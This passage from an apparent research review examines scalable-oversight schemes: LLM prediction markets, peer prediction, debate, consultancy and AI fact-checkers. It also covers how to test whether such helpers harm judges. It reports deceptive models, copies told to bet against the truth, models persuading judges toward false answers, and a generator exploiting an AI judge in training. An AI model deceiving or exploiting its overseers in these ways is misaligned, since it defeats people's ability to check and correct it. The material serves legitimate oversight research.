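where *c* is a constant that the designer chooses. The best stake is *A*/(2*c*), or zero if *A* is negative. The stakes then serve as weights when the market averages the forecasts, so a model that expects to do worse than the rest has no influence. If the comparison were with the judge's own forecast, a helper would drop out whenever it expected to fall below the break-even point.

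Luo and colleagues tested this with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small network attached to each model learned from past payouts how much to stake. The combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that had access to the internals of all the models at once. But overconfident models may stake too much, and correcting this requires questions with known answers.

Small models can be very overconfident. Begin and colleagues had copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. A copy bet only when its confidence was higher than the current price, but its confidence was usually between 90% and 100%, regardless of its accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70%.

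Adding more copies didn't help because they made the same mistakes. If the errors of *N* traders have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent traders. The measured correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies worth 1.4 traders, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1.43. Between different model families, the correlation was 0.40. Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the better-rated of two answers, seems to be a major cause. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model.

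Begin and colleagues also told some copies to bet against the truth. With one hostile copy among the ten, the market was right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for a group discussion among the same mix of copies. With nine, the market was right 60% of the time and the discussion 44%. The market therefore lost less accuracy as the number of hostile copies rose, but with nine it was still about ten points less accurate than a single honest copy.

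More capable models may be better at recognizing when they don't know the answer. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave each trader a private clue and tested whether prices reflected all the clues. They usually did in simple cases, but less often when traders had to reason about what others knew. In the hardest case, the most capable models did not succeed more often, but their prices tended to stay near 50%, whereas earlier models' prices were confidently wrong. A confidently wrong price could mislead a judge, who can easily disregard a price of 50%.

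### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

Peer prediction rewards models without known answers or a verdict on who is right. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested, a model called the expert predicts what one participant answered, with and without seeing another participant's answer. If the expert gives the target answer a probability *P* at first and *P*′ after reading the other answer, that other answer scores

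log *P*′ − log *P*.

Raising the probability from 10% to 40% scores 1.39. The reasoning is that honest, informative answers better predict the truth, and so what others will answer.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then used peer prediction scores to train it to be truthful again. The expert model had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having the same small model, or one with 7 billion parameters, judge the answers directly.

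They also measured the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and a negative correlation means that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment by the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
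| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct judgment with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. It therefore failed harmfully when the participants were weak relative to the expert, though it is meant for participants who are strong relative to the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can work out the answer alone needs the participants' answers less. That could explain why scores would be unrelated to correctness, but not why they would favor wrong answers.

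Whether the method favors honest answers also depends on how many participants are deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

Weak models might cause the same problem without any deception. The theorem behind peer prediction concerns honesty, and a model can honestly report a false belief. If most participants share a mistake, each wrong answer helps the expert predict the others' answers, while a correct answer may not. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can also help predict other people's mistakes, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong. But a weak expert may not be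 able to draw that inference from the answer. The correlated errors that Begin and colleagues found suggest that shared mistakes would be common among copies of one small model. Qiu and colleagues tested groups that included deliberate deceivers, but did not test groups whose members honestly shared a mistake.

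## How can one detect a harmful scheme and return to plain feedback?

The most direct way to detect a harmful scheme is to test it on items with known answers before relying on it. A developer can't tell from the output whether the scheme is doing harm, because a debate between weak models still ends in a verdict, and a critic that has misunderstood a program can still write a fluent critique.

### Three accuracies to measure before deployment

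A developer can detect a harmful scheme by comparing the accuracy of the judge alone, the helper alone, and the judge with the helper. If the judge does worse with the helper than without it, the developer should go back to plain feedback. If the helper alone is the most accurate of the three, the judge would do better by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every oversight scheme with this kind of simple deference and with open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges in which a scheme had beaten open consultancy that used a leading model as the consultant.

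Elasky and colleagues propose a shorter audit, which tests whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But the evidence for this audit comes from five pairs of models, so a developer who has questions with known answers should also measure how accurate the judge is with the critic's help.

A judge's accuracy on the items the assistant got wrong is better evidence of whether the judge checked anything than the judge's written reasoning, which may only retrace the assistant's argument. Jain and colleagues say that raters over-rely on an assistant if they do worse on those items than unaided raters do. They tested several displays on the 280 sentences where their fact-checker was less accurate than people.

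| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No better than unaided | No worse |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79% against 71%) | No worse (64% against 62%) |
| Verdict only | Better | Not significantly worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No better | No worse |

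Raters over-relied on the checker when they saw its verdict with its confidence or reasoning, even though the display warned them that the verdict could be wrong. Showing opposing cases, a kind of one-turn debate, neither helped nor hurt. These contained twice as much text as any other display, so raters may have ignored them.

### Checking can strengthen a wrong belief

Judges who try to verify an answer may still miss the error. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so the list didn't help, and neither group did better than if they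 had copied GPT-4's answers.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A weaker model would probably write a less useful list.

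Showing people an argument for each answer may partly protect them when a chatbot is wrong. In the earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of them these arguments before they talked to the chatbot. These people were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but this comparison was exploratory, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

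### How many items does the test need?

Small losses are expensive to detect. Suppose one group of items goes to the judge alone and a separate group to the judge with the helper, with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items. For a fall from 70% to 65%, this is about 1,370 items in each group, or 2,740 in all. With 300 items in each group, the test would miss the loss about three times out of four. A small test that finds no significant harm is therefore a poor reason to keep a helper. It is safer to make direct judgment the default and use a helper only once it has shown a gain.

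Judging the same items both ways can make the test much smaller. Let *b* be the share of items that the judge gets right alone and wrong with the helper, and *c* the share for which the reverse is true. The number of items needed is then about

7.85 × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)².

If the helper turns 10% of verdicts from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by five points, but about 470 items are enough to detect the drop. The test needs more items as the judge changes more verdicts. If the two verdicts on each item were statistically independent, it would need about 1,380, still only half of the original total.

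For yes-or-no verdicts, pairing also saves expert time. When the judge reaches the same verdict with and without the helper, both verdicts are right or both are wrong, so experts don't need to settle that item to compare accuracy. In the 470-item test, they would have to settle only the 15% of items on which the verdicts differ, or about 70. Even without known answers, if the verdicts differ on 3% of items, the helper can't have lowered accuracy across the whole set by more than three points.

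Pairing is easy with an AI judge, which can start afresh each time, but a person remembers the first attempt. Carro and colleagues asked people for an answer before and after a debate, but Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on AI advice less if they have to commit to an answer first. A before-and-after test could therefore make a scheme look safer than it will be in use. Giving the same items to different people avoids this, but differences between the people add noise.

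Human judges are also expensive. Recchia and colleagues planned their main experiment to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points. Paying 106 people $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each cost about $89,000 before bonuses.

Known answers are scarcest on the tasks where people most need help. Xu and colleagues had to combine three sets of questions about deception to choose one confidence threshold because each set was too small. Jain and colleagues expect this shortage to get worse as models approach experts' ability. A developer can test on easier items instead, but the judge and the helper will probably both do better on those, so the result could be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

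### Does the scheme reward honesty?

The judge's accuracy can be misleading if the developer plans to train a model on the verdicts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever a model argues. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate. But the judge would reward a false answer just as much as a true one, so training on its verdicts would not encourage honesty.

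Their alternative is the agent score difference. Let *P* be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it. Let *Q* be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

log *P* − log *Q*.

For the judge who believes everything, *P* and *Q* are both 1 and the difference is zero.

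Suppose a judge working alone gives the right answer a probability of 70%. A helper who argues for the right answer raises this to 80%, but a helper who argues for the wrong answer can persuade the judge to give the wrong answer 60%. An honest helper therefore makes the judge more accurate, but the reward for honesty falls from log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 0.85 to log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. If we tested only accuracy, we would count this helper as an improvement.

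Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. Their version equals 2(*P* − *Q*), so the highest possible score is 2. The judge alone scored 1.24, and debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on the format. A single argument with no reply scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate.

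The accuracy test is still needed alongside this measure, particularly when the helper is weak. Because the experimenters tell the model which answer to defend, the score does not reflect how often the model would choose a wrong answer by mistake. The score is also an average, so it can hide a few questions on which lying is well rewarded.

### When should the judge defer?

The simplest rule is to use the helper only on the kinds of items where the test has shown a gain. On those items, the judge can still choose when to rely on help, for example by answering alone when they know the answer and deferring to the model otherwise.

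Recchia and colleagues think that many people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did this. On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Hard questions could also have produced this pattern by leading to longer conversations. But the pattern did not appear on questions about a long story, whose answers participants could not have known beforehand.

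Recchia and colleagues object that this strategy isn't meaningful oversight. It works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it leaves them unable to catch the model's mistakes on everything else. For a weak helper, though, it is a sensible precaution, because the judge still gets right the cases they would have got right alone.

The strategy requires people to judge accurately how much they know. In Recchia and colleagues' 192-person experiment, people who thought they were doing better than guessing were right only 60% of the time before talking to the chatbot, well below the chatbot's own accuracy.

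One can instead use the model's confidence to decide which cases to leave to people. Jain and colleagues had some success giving people the sentences on which the checker was unsure, and overall accuracy rose further, from 89.3% to 91.3%, when those people also saw the checker's evidence. But Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, and some of the raters who saw the evidence had already practiced the task.

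When Xu and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate items, the gain almost disappeared. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule could have gained almost nine points. Those items were hard to find because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The small Llama model was nearly always over 90% confident, which suggests that such rules would work even less well with weak helpers.

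Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on items where it was unsure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. So people mainly adopted the model's correct suggestions and rarely corrected its mistakes.

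### Confident judges and majority votes

A developer can also keep only the verdicts that judges are confident in. Carro and colleagues found that people who had watched a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75%, but only 27.6% of judgments passed. The judgments below that threshold were therefore right about 56% of the time. The threshold selects better verdicts but doesn't improve any of them, so it raises overall accuracy only if the developer has a better way to decide the rest.

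A confidence threshold chosen for one format may not suit another. After consultancy, people's average confidence was 73, though fewer than half were right. After debate, average confidence was 68, and 58% were right. The same threshold would probably accept more wrong verdicts from consultancy than from debate.

To test voting, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%, or two more groups. These gains come mostly from the debate, since the majority ended up barely more accurate than single judgments, which were right 61.3% of the time. If the judges had made mistakes independently, a majority would have been right about 67% of the time. The majority may have fallen short of that because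 people who watched the same debate fell for the same bad argument.

Voting helped AI judges even less. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% before a debate to 53.8% after it, and neither that gain nor the further gain from using seven copies was significant. Carro and colleagues had instructed most of the judges in each group to start from the same belief, and the vote tended to preserve it. They did not test voting with the small open models, but it would probably not have helped Gemma-3-4B, which was right less than half the time after a debate.

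### Which safeguards have faced weak models?

Researchers have tested few of these safeguards with a helper that is worse than the judge.

| Safeguard | Tested by | Weak helper? | Weak judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the critic with the judge | Elasky and colleagues | Partly: two critics had no clear advantage over the judge | Yes, small AI models |
| Agent score difference | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | No | Yes, one small AI model |
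| Showing evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues | Yes, a checker less accurate than the raters | No, people only |
| Using people where the model is unsure | Jain and colleagues | Yes, on the same sentences | No, people only |
| Keeping only confident judges | Carro and colleagues | No | No, people only |
| Voting | Carro and colleagues | No | No, people and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Word limits and rebuttals in training | Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes, for rebuttals |

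A safeguard that works at first may stop working. Evidence without a verdict no longer helped Jain and colleagues' raters once they had practiced, so a developer should repeat the test as judges improve. During training, the test also has to use answers from the current model, which may have learned to exploit errors that were rare at the start.

If the helper only advises on single verdicts, the developer can return to plain feedback simply by no longer showing its output to the judge. But a model trained on harmful verdicts keeps what it has learned, so the developer would have to restore a version saved before the harm began and continue training it with direct judgments. Direct judgments can also fail in training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the generator exploited the AI judge sooner when there was no critic. If the judge's unaided verdicts are also making the model worse,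 the developer has to stop training on them or find a better judge.
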